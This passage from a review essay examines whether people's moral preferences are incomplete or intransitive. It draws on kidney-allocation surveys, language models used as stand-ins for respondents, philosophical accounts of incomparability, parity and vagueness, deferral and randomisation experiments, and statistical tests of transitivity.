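McElfresh and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people flip the coin. Each participant answered 40 questions about pairs of patients with random ages, numbers of dependants and drinking habits. The researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The five indecision models all give each patient a utility and add noise, but they differ in what makes a person undecided. The table shows how many people each model fitted best, excluding 26 people who had the coin option but never used it.

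| Model | When the person is undecided | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The utilities are close | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | The utilities are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | Both utilities are low | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | Both utilities are high | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is ahead on every feature by a set margin | 0 | 2 |
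| Standard choice model | No account of indecision | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | At random | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | Whatever fits | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation fits everyone. The small-difference model, Luce's semiorder with added noise, did well in both groups, but so did other models, and the margins were small. When people could choose the coin, the best of the five models typically assigned a probability of 44% to a person's actual answer and the worst assigned 39%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. Twenty answers per person are too few to establish why a particular person hesitates.

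In the forced-choice column, "small difference" and "large difference" predicted people's answers equally well, even though they are opposite explanations of indecision. Forced answers therefore contain very little information about why people would have preferred not to choose.

The conflict model, which applies the unanimity rule across features, was not the best fit for any participant who had the option to flip a coin. The simplest way of building a partial order therefore did poorly, perhaps because a strict version of the rule leaves most pairs of random patients unranked. McElfresh and colleagues did not test partial orders that include some judgements about trade-offs, as the first doctor's does, so the result doesn't count against such orders.

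### Language models as stand-ins

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested whether language models could answer in people's place. They put 14 questions of the same kind to each model 60 times. Without a coin option, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. When there was a coin option, the models rarely used it. Changing its wording to "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

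The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so these rates may not hold today. To try to fix the problem, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting new answers rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a small neural network trained on the same data. The models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip on more than 75% of the questions where the person had.

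Some of those misses were unavoidable because the models were given information only about the two patients, not about who was answering, and people differ in which cases they find hard. A system trained on pooled answers can learn how often people hesitate without learning which cases make a particular doctor hesitate.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six questions recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats hard to spot. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, where each recurring question appeared twice per session.

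When one patient was clearly ahead, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the second study's three controversial questions, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependant, had waited seven years and would be able to work more hours. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to a recurring question.

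Someone who answered at random 20 times would still give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time, so 86% is well above chance. But 86% is an average, so it could mean that everyone leaned one way and occasionally wavered, or that about a third of people answered at random while the rest never changed. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, so people clearly differed in how consistent they were.

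Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of reversals. In the second study, a message asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial questions, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds instead of six. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to score both patients, and found more reversals when the scores were close. This finding is partly circular, because they estimated the weights from answers that included the reversals.

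A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided that problem by estimating the weights from the other questions only, and close calls still predicted reversals. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a recurring question 6% to 20% of the time, and did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

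To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Such comparisons need a baseline, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. In the second Boerstler study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. But when the researchers simulated a person who followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89%, so most of the apparent change in people's reasoning was estimation error.

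People in the larger study changed in different ways. Keswani and colleagues split them at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and that of their fitted models.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex start |
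| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing which features mattered most |

A model trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. It also tended to get worse for the last group over time.

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference a system should follow when a person's answers change. They conclude that choices alone cannot show whether someone who comes to rely on fewer features is tired or has worked out what matters. The person may also find the options incomparable, but neither study could detect this because both used forced choice. More elaborate models of the same answers, such as those in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which reuses the Boerstler data, cannot detect it either, because participants had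 no way to report it.

The timing of reversals would help distinguish random picking from a change of view. A person who is picking at random should reverse as often within a session as between sessions, while a person whose view has changed should be consistent within each session. Both studies repeated questions within sessions, but their main measure of stability combines repeats within and between sessions.

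### Several priorities in one person

Interviews are a more direct way to find hesitation. Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about how kidneys should be allocated for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), and each participant talked through three comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, or saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of the three comparisons. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and 20 for a patient without one, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

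This recoding is the only new human evidence in the paper. It shows that hesitation is common. However, someone can hedge and still reach a firm judgement, so 18 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many people find options incomparable.

The rest of the paper develops a mathematical model of such a person, who has several weighted priorities, such as saving the most years of life or helping those who have waited longest. Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of decision rules rather than of single patients. A decision rule specifies who gets the kidney in every possible case.

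To answer a question about two patients, the person works out how strongly each priority favours one over the other, multiplies by the priority's weight, and adds up the evidence on each side separately. Call the totals s⁺ and s⁻. Two thresholds then determine the person's state of mind:

- If the combined evidence, s⁺ + s⁻, is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the combined evidence is high enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is too small a share of it, the person is in conflict.
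- Otherwise, the person favours the side with more evidence.

The model can reproduce the first doctor's judgements if each extra year of life or of waiting counts as one point, and the doctor needs at least four points of combined evidence and a difference of at least half the total.

| Pair | Points for each | Combined | Difference as a share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and Bruno | 4 and 1 | 5 | 60% | Amara |
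| Amara and Celia | 7 and 8 | 15 | 7% | Conflict |
| Bruno and Celia | 3 and 7 | 10 | 40% | Conflict |

A single score would show only that Celia is one point ahead of Amara. Keeping the two sides separate also shows that the doctor has strong reasons both ways.

"Indifferent" here means that little is at stake between the options, which is broader than judging them exactly equal. When each priority can judge a case on its own, the model's firm preferences never form a cycle, because the favoured patient always has the higher total score. But under this definition the doctor can firmly prefer patient X to Y and Y to Z, yet be indifferent between X and Z. Suppose a firm preference requires a difference of only 20% of the total points. X would gain three more years than Y but has waited two years less, so X wins by three points to two. Y would gain two years less than Z but has waited three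 years longer, so Y also wins by three to two. X is then one year ahead of Z on both counts, but that makes only two points, below the threshold of four, so the doctor counts as indifferent between them. Requiring a difference of at least half the total, as in the table, rules this out.

Flanigan and Si prove that the usual statistical models of choice are a special case of theirs, including Bradley–Terry, the standard form of noisy utility maximisation. These models correspond to a person who can judge every case on its own and whose two thresholds are both zero, so any hesitation is just noise. Relaxing either condition creates a separate problem for forced choice.

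### Priorities about the whole rule

Some priorities can't be used to judge a case on its own. Suppose a hospital will allocate two kidneys, each to either Amara's clinic or Bruno's, and a doctor cares only that neither clinic goes without. The first kidney should then go to whichever clinic won't get the second. If the doctor doesn't know where the second will go, the reasons for choosing each clinic are equally strong, and the priority gives no answer. Asked about both kidneys together, the doctor could immediately answer that each clinic should get one.

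Flanigan and Si prove that adding or removing a priority with this perfect symmetry changes only how noisy a person's answers to single comparisons appear, so no amount of such data can reveal the priority's weight. If someone gives 90% of the weight to equality between two recipients and 10% to helping family, the comparisons reveal only the priority on family, and the software recommends giving family everything. As the weight on equality approaches 100%, the recommended rule approaches the worst possible one by the person's own standards.

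Proportionality, the view that each group should get a certain share, can vanish in the same way, or the software can misinterpret it. Suppose the doctor wants Amara's clinic to get 55% of the kidneys and Bruno's 45%. With two kidneys, one each is best. But leaving Amara's clinic with none would be slightly worse than leaving Bruno's with none, so when the doctor considers either kidney alone, she slightly favours Amara's clinic. Software that follows both answers sends both kidneys there. Priorities of this kind can also produce cyclic answers, although each priority is a transitive ranking.

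These theorems depend on how people fill in the missing background. The proof assumes that a person treats all possible rules for the other cases alike. A real doctor might assume that the other kidneys will go where they usually go, and the doctor's answer would then reveal something about equality. The perfect cancellation also comes from small, symmetrical examples. For larger problems with three or more recipients, Flanigan and Si prove only that an egalitarian's answer to any single question depends on what happens in the other cases.

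Offering an "undecided" answer doesn't solve this problem, because the question itself leaves something out. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet tested this with people.

### What an "undecided" answer is worth

The paper's evidence on the harm of forcing answers comes from simulations. Flanigan and Si created 40 artificial people, each with random weights on five features, and had a learning program choose which questions to ask them. They gave the program the features, and it had to estimate the weights.

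First, the simulated people had to choose even when they were undecided, which they did in one of three ways. The program wrongly treated these choices as ordinary noisy preferences.

| How they settled hard cases | Average loss per decision | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

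The average loss is measured as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst choice, and the largest loss as a share of the biggest such gap. Forced answers thus did little damage to typical decisions but could do a lot of damage to rare ones. They also distorted the estimated weights by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, which matters to anyone who reads the weights as a statement of the person's values.

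Next, Flanigan and Si let the simulated people say they were undecided. At moderate levels of indecision, the program estimated the weights accurately after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for a program that used forced answers under ideal conditions and 0.34 for one that discarded every question the person couldn't answer. An "undecided" answer is informative because it means neither option can be far ahead, which limits the weights from both sides, whereas "A is better" limits them from only one.

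Separating conflict from indifference hardly improved learning. Reporting indecision also stopped helping when the simulated people were undecided about almost everything.

The savings may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might choose "undecided" to avoid effort. They add that the benefit may depend on letting the program choose its questions.

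### A practical protocol

For each pair, a survey should offer four answers: A is better, B is better, they are exactly equal, and "I can't say which is better". Respondents who choose the last answer should be asked why. For example, there may be strong reasons on both sides, the difference may be too small to matter, some information may be missing, or they may not want to be responsible. The simulations suggest that a single "undecided" answer is enough for estimating weights. A partial-order model needs more detail, because it can merge exactly equal options but must keep incomparable ones apart.

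Researchers should ask who has the better claim before they ask what to do. They should offer a coin flip as an answer only to the second question. If the hospital needs a definite choice, researchers can ask for it at the end and store it in a separate field, so that nobody later mistakes it for a judgement about who has the better claim.

The survey should repeat some questions, mainly those with real trade-offs and those the person couldn't answer the first time. Asking each question twice per session, with the patients' positions swapped, in three sessions a few days apart gives six answers. Someone choosing at random between two patients would give the same answer all six times only 3% of the time, compared with half the time if asked only twice. The survey should also repeat a few pairs in which one patient is better in every respect. People almost never reverse their answers to these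 pairs, so a reversal suggests inattention, and repeated "can't say" answers to them suggest that the person is avoiding the task.

At least a few questions should describe a batch of decisions, such as two ways of allocating the next ten kidneys. Single comparisons should state what to assume about the other cases. The survey should also ask people to explain in their own words how the allocation should work overall.

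The record should include every answer, with its date, response time, order of presentation and the exact wording of the options. "Can't say" should be recorded as given, because converting it into a tie, half a vote for each side or a missing value would add an assumption. The record should also distinguish pairs the person declined to rank from pairs nobody asked about. When repeated answers conflict, the builder should keep all of them and mark the pair as unstable instead of entering the more frequent answer as the person's judgement.

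## Telling incomparability from indifference and ignorance

People who answer "I can't say which is better" cannot always tell whether the options are exactly equal, the options are incomparable, or some information is missing. To avoid relying on people's own explanations, philosophers improve one option slightly and ask for the comparison again.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose a regional official has money for one of two projects. The first is a flood barrier that should save four lives over the next decade. The second would rescue the only archive of a small people's language and history, which is rotting. After careful thought, the official judges that neither project is better. A questioner then describes an improved barrier that would also prevent one serious injury, which gives three judgements:

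1. Neither the barrier (A) nor the archive (B) is better.
2. The improved barrier (A+) is better than the original barrier (A).
3. The improved barrier (A+) is not better than the archive (B).

If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equal. Neither is better than the other, so they are incomparable.

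Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) traces the current debate to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 called this pattern the "mark of incommensurability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce had already published a version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The test assumes transitivity, so a positive result cannot also be evidence that the official's judgements are transitive. Someone who denies that equality is transitive could accept all three judgements and still call A and B equal. A negative result doesn't prove equality, because the improvement may have been large enough to make A+ better than B even if A and B were incomparable. The third judgement has to be that A+ is *not* better than B, so an official who doesn't know whether A+ is better has not made it.

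A single small improvement also can't rule out Luce's explanation, in which the official has one scale but doesn't notice small differences. The questioner can rule it out with a series of improvements, for example by varying the number of lives the barrier would save.

| Lives saved by the barrier | Official's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The archive is better |
| 3 to 7 | Can't say |
| 8 or more | The barrier is better |

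The official answered "can't say" when comparing the archive with five different barriers, which neither exact equality nor a fixed threshold can explain. Exact equality could explain at most one of these answers, because the archive cannot be exactly as good as two barriers when one of them is better than the other. A fixed threshold could explain at most two. The official ranks a barrier that saves four lives above one that saves three, so each extra life must add more than the threshold. The best and worst of any three barriers therefore differ by more than two thresholds, and the archive cannot be within one threshold of both.

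### True incomparability or a fourth relation

Philosophers disagree about why a case passes the test. Raz holds that the options are incomparable, because lives and cultural memory are different kinds of value and nothing guarantees a common measure. He also argued that refusing to compare is part of some relationships, so that someone who would trade time with a spouse for the right sum of money has misunderstood what marriage is.

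A difference in kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the official easily compares the archive with a barrier that saves one life or eight. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) builds on this point with its chaining argument. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart. A series of small improvements, each in one respect, could turn Talentlessi into Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that any of these steps could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she infers that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Yet neither seems more creative, and the small-improvement test suggests that they are not equally creative. Chang concludes that a fourth relation holds between them, which she calls being "on a par".

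The same reasoning applies to the official's choice. A barrier that saves two lives is worse than the archive, so the two are comparable. If that barrier is improved in steps, each preventing one more injury or death, it eventually becomes the barrier that saves four lives.

Chang accepts an exception to the chaining argument. Suppose two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another. A unanimity rule leaves the situations unranked. If the first person's level in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, that situation becomes better, so one small step has made an incomparable pair comparable. Chang therefore limits the argument to cases where people can balance one consideration against another. A model-builder who ranks options by unanimity can't use it to show that the unranked pairs are on a par.

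*Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) raises the main objection and argues that the chaining argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. In the same way, comparability could disappear over many small steps even if no single step seems to end it. Chang anticipated the objection and suggested that comparability, unlike being a heap, does not come in degrees, though she was not sure that this settles the matter. If Elson is right, parity loses its main supporting argument, but it could still exist.

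### Vagueness

John Broome argues in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book that vagueness explains all these cases. "Better", like "bald", has borderline cases. On the theory of vagueness Broome uses, a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. For the official, each sharpening could be an exchange rate that makes the archive worth some number of lives between 2.5 and 7.5. At every rate, the archive is better than a barrier that saves two lives and worse than one that saves eight. If the barrier saves three to seven lives, the answer depends on the rate, so neither project is definitely better.

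One argument for this view is that the official's difficulty seems to come in degrees. The case for choosing a barrier over the archive is stronger if the barrier saves seven lives than if it saves three, although the official ranks neither barrier against the archive. Vagueness explains this, because the larger barrier is better than the archive at every rate at which the smaller one is, and at others too. If both barriers were incomparable with the archive, they would each be related to it in the same way. Broome adds that only vagueness explains why someone must have chosen wrongly if a series of choices leaves them with a worse option than one they turned down.

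Broome once made a more ambitious argument using the "collapsing principle", which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Because "better" always has vague boundaries, this principle would rule out cases where neither option is better and they are definitely not equal. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who wants only to holiday in a large country. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Comparing France with China, which is definitely large, implies by the same reasoning that France is definitely not large.

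Chang's strongest reply to the vagueness view is that an arbitrary choice can resolve a borderline case of a vague term but not a hard comparison. If Herbert is borderline bald and someone has to sort him into "bald" or "not bald", a coin flip is good enough, and two people who sorted him differently would have nothing left to argue about. Chang contrasts this with a choice between keeping a promise and bringing great happiness to many people. A coin flip could decide what to do, but it couldn't settle which act is morally better, and two people who gave different answers would still disagree.

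A defender of vagueness might answer that people care which sharpening of "morally better" they adopt because so much depends on it. Chang replies that the stakes of a comparison don't determine whether it is true. Her reply shows that a coin flip cannot settle a moral question, but it leaves open whether some kinds of vagueness require a substantive argument to resolve. Chang allows for this possibility and asks its defenders to explain how such vagueness would work.

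### Ignorance

The last explanation is that one project is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the official doesn't know which. The test relies on judgements about very different options, where people are most likely to be wrong. The official may have been too confident in saying that neither project was better.

Chang's first answer is a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. There is no hidden fact about which drink tastes better to this person, so the test works. It is much less clear that the test works in ethics, where a sincere judgement can be wrong.

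Chang therefore adds a case without that authority. An appointments committee studies the work of two philosophers in great detail and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Its members base this conclusion on positive evidence, not just on their failure to find a winner. If such conclusions are common and always wrong, anyone who attributes them to ignorance has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

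She also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on any particular comparison. Assume that preventing one more injury can never turn a barrier that is worse than the archive into one that is better. As the barrier improves step by step, it must then pass through a stage where it is neither better nor worse. If it were equal to the archive at that stage, improving it by half a step would make it better, and reducing it by half a step would make it worse. One full step would then separate worse from better, which contradicts the assumption. Someone who believes in an unknown ranking will reject the assumption and say that there is an exact tipping point that nobody can identify.

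Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further in *The case for comparability* (2023), arguing that for every comparative expression in natural language, one of any two things it applies to is at least as good, tall or heavy as the other. They also treat transitivity as part of the logic of comparatives. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the word means. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers one group of their arguments for comparability, which starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good.

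If transitivity and completeness both belong to the logic of "better", a partial order cannot fully describe which projects are better. It could still accurately describe the official's judgments, because the official may judge neither project better even if one of them is.

### What one "unranked" state leaves out

A partial order records all four cases in the same way.

| Explanation | Is one project better? | What could close the gap? | What "unranked" leaves out |
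|---|---|---|---|
| True incomparability | No | A change in the official's values | Nothing |
| Parity | No | A change in the official's values | That the projects are comparable |
| Vagueness | No definite answer | A more precise meaning of "better" | How close each project is to being better |
| Ignorance | Yes, unless they are equal | Finding out | How likely each answer is |

The explanations also support different conclusions. The official cannot rank the archive against a barrier that saves four lives or against one that saves six. If the cause is vagueness or ignorance, then either the larger barrier is better than the archive or the archive is better than the smaller barrier, because any exchange rate must be below six or above four. If the projects are truly incomparable or on a par, both claims are false. CP-nets assume that the person has a complete ranking, so they suit ignorance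 and Broome's kind of vagueness, but not true incomparability or parity.

Chang objects that partial orders leave out one of the attitudes a rational person can have towards two options. One remedy is to store a set of reasonable preferences instead of a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal of this kind by Wlodek Rabinowicz. In it, A is better than B if rationality requires preferring A, and the two are on a par if rationality permits preferring either. Because people may also have no preference, the proposal allows for 15 relations between two options.

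Some pairs are unranked only because of the unanimity rule, so none of the four explanations fits them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme example in which preventing the Holocaust is unranked against having a piece of cake. The rule can also leave a pair unranked when the person considers the two options exactly equal. A model-builder needs to check that the person, and not just the method, left the pair unranked before asking which explanation is right.

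### Paying to postpone a choice

Economists have looked for incomplete preferences in behavior, mostly by letting people avoid choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of money. Participants could commit immediately to a slightly better lottery or a slightly larger sum, or keep both original options open for a week.

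In this version of the small-improvement test, postponing the choice means giving up the improvement. Someone who found the original options exactly equal would do better to commit, because either improved option would beat both originals. Postponing therefore counts as evidence that the person had not ranked the originals. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". An earlier paper, *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), reports that two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness, and that the average on the paper's measure was about 17%.

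People may also postpone out of ignorance, because they expect to know more about their needs a week later. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the design must assume a link between incomplete preferences and a desire to keep options open.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Their own experiment offered randomisation instead of delay. Each of 55 participants made 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. One urn had a known mix, which changed in steps of five balls across the choices, taking the chance of winning from certain to zero. The other had an unknown mix that stayed the same. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random draw.

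The choices form a series like the official's. If a participant has a complete ranking, at most one known mix can be exactly as good as the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who made plainly inferior choices at either end of the series, which left 35 participants. Of these, 48% chose the random draw at least twice and more than 35% chose it at least three times. If people notice a five-point change in their chance of winning, a fixed threshold also can't explain choosing the random draw three or more times.

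A second experiment replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% of participants then chose the random draw at most once. Careless answers are therefore unlikely to explain the first result. In a third experiment, Cettolin and Riedl raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. About 60% of participants chose the draw at least twice, and they tended to do so when the known urn offered a better chance of winning than before. We would expect this from people who had a range of estimates for the unknown urn.

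The results are good evidence that people have incomplete preferences when they don't know the odds. They are weak evidence of incomparable values, because most of the incompleteness disappeared once people knew the odds, even though they still had to weigh risk against certainty.

Some people may also like randomising. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up test from the published version of the urn study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). Among people who had chosen the random draw more than once, half were never willing to pay a small amount for it, which fits incomplete preferences. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests they wanted the randomness itself.

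### Deferring a choice between headsets

In two experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets, and one participant in four won a headset they had chosen. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if that menu later counted. The analysis covers 282 people. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on roughly half of the menus.

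Of the people who could defer, 71% made choices without cycles, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined. Part of it arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have avoided cycles on the same menus, which shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to about four.

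A personality questionnaire provides better evidence that forcing people to choose makes them contradict themselves. Among people who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third avoided cycles, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. Among people who could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%, so indecisive people did no worse. However, a further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could defer.

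It is less clear why people deferred. In the first experiment, deferring gave them a chance to try the headsets before their final choice, so they may have wanted information. In the second, people learned nothing new by deferring but did so about as often, which suggests that information was not the main reason. But the researchers had to exclude 58 people from the first experiment who deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, and so cannot have been struggling to compare two options.

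### How much of this concerns ethics

None of these experiments involved an ethical choice. Two used lotteries or urns, and one mainly used headsets. The closest ethical evidence comes from the kidney-allocation research, but its coin flips do not distinguish equal claims from incomparable ones.

The laboratory results may understate how often people find ethical options incomparable, because a flood barrier and an archive serve quite different values, while two headsets differ in price and features. But people also have more reasons to avoid an ethical choice. Someone who pays to postpone a decision about who lives may have a firm view and not want to be responsible for acting on it. Ignorance is also harder to rule out, because an official isn't the authority on how much a people's history matters in the way a shopper can be on which headset they like.

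Researchers could adapt the urn experiment to ethics with few changes. They could ask about barriers that save between one and ten lives, in a random order, and count how often each person can't say whether the barrier or the archive is better. They could then provide any facts the person asks for, such as whether copies of the archive exist elsewhere, and repeat the questions. If the person can now rank the projects, the missing facts were probably the obstacle. If they still can't, all four explanations remain possible, because the person may still not know how much the archive matters compared with a life, and more facts about the projects may not settle that.

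## Testing whether a person's judgements are transitive

If a person's judgements really form a cycle, a partial-order model does not describe them correctly. But a person may answer the same question differently at different times, so a cycle in their answers may come from a mistake.

Suppose a fourth doctor has a full ranking (Amara, then Bruno, then Celia) but answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. If only the answer about Amara and Celia is wrong, which happens 8.1% of the time, the three answers form a cycle. If only that answer is right, which happens 0.9% of the time, they form the opposite cycle. A survey of seven patients contains 35 groups of three, so this doctor would produce about three cycles on average without having any cyclic judgements. An error rate of 10% is not high, since people in the Boerstler study departed from their usual answers to controversial kidney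 questions slightly more often than that.

Counting the cycles doesn't help much either. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a hypothetical person who compares 102 options, numbered from 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the person prefers 0 to 2, the answers contain one cycle of three options. If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles. In both cases, changing one answer would produce a perfect ranking.

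### Three tests for noisy answers

Researchers therefore ask each question many times and test the percentages. The three main tests make different assumptions about why answers vary. The names below are those in Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), *Do large language models rank moral values?*

| Test | What the percentages must fit | Why answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking, with the higher option chosen at least half the time in every pair | Mistakes, which may be frequent |
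| High certainty model | One ranking, with the higher option chosen at least 90% of the time in every pair | Rare mistakes |
| Random utility model | Some mixture of transitive rankings | The person's ranking changes from one choice to the next |

The weak utility model requires only that a person who usually prefers A to B, and B to C, also usually prefers A to C.

The random utility model imposes a limit called the triangle inequality. Write P(AB) for the share of occasions on which the person chooses A over B. For any three options,

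P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

Suppose a doctor chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The doctor's ranking at the moment of choice doesn't put A over B on 10% of occasions and doesn't put B over C on 10%, so it must do both on at least 80%. Because every ranking is transitive, it also puts A over C on those occasions. A doctor who chose A over C only 70% of the time would break the limit of 1, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

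That doctor still passes the majority check, so the two models can give different results. Failing the random utility model also doesn't prove that judgements are cyclic, because a doctor with one fixed ranking could produce the same figures by making mistakes 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% of the time on the third.

When there are at most five options and the person must choose one from each pair, percentages that satisfy every triangle inequality always fit some mixture of rankings. Larger sets of options require further conditions. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues used a computer to check directly whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce the percentages.

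### A majority cycle at 60% and at 70%

Suppose a doctor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. The majorities form a cycle, so the weak utility model fails. The random utility model still fits, because the doctor chooses A over C 40% of the time, and 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the model's limit of 1. The following mixture, spread over 15 occasions, produces these percentages.

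| Ranking, best first | Occasions | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Regenwetter and colleagues give an everyday example of a majority cycle in which the person's preferences are transitive each day. An academic adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days. She can meet her student at A, B or C, and the order of these places by distance is different for each building. Given a choice of two, she always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A doctor's ranking might change similarly, for instance because a recent death on the waiting list makes time waited seem more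 important that day.

If a person makes each of the judgements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can produce those choices. Adding the rates for "A over B" and "B over C" and subtracting the rate for "A over C" gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is over the limit of 1. Any single ranking can contain at most two of the three judgements, so a person who always follows some ranking can agree with them at most two-thirds of the time on average, however often the ranking changes.

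The test can reject transitive rankings but cannot establish that a person has them, so passing at 60% does not show that the doctor's judgements are transitive. A doctor who firmly holds the cycle but answers wrongly 40% of the time would give the same percentages, as would one who switches between the cycle and its opposite. Someone who flips a coin for every question also passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1.

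Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes many answers. If each question is repeated 20 times, a doctor at 70% would fail an ordinary significance test only about one time in ten.

### How a partial order fares on these tests

The first doctor in the first example has to choose even when a pair is unranked, and so always picks Amara over Bruno but flips a coin whenever Celia is involved. These choices fit the random utility model, though only just, because they match those of a doctor who puts Celia first half the time and last half the time. The true percentages also fit the weak utility model. But even if a researcher asks each question 99 times, the observed majorities will form a cycle one time in four, because the coin flips favour neither option. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of majorities can produce many false alarms when people choose at close to 50%.

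The second doctor, whose preferences are intransitive, always picks Amara over Bruno and Bruno over Celia, but flips a coin between Amara and Celia. This doctor passes the majority check, because 50% counts as "at least half", but violates the triangle inequality, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.

### Evidence from partners and gambles
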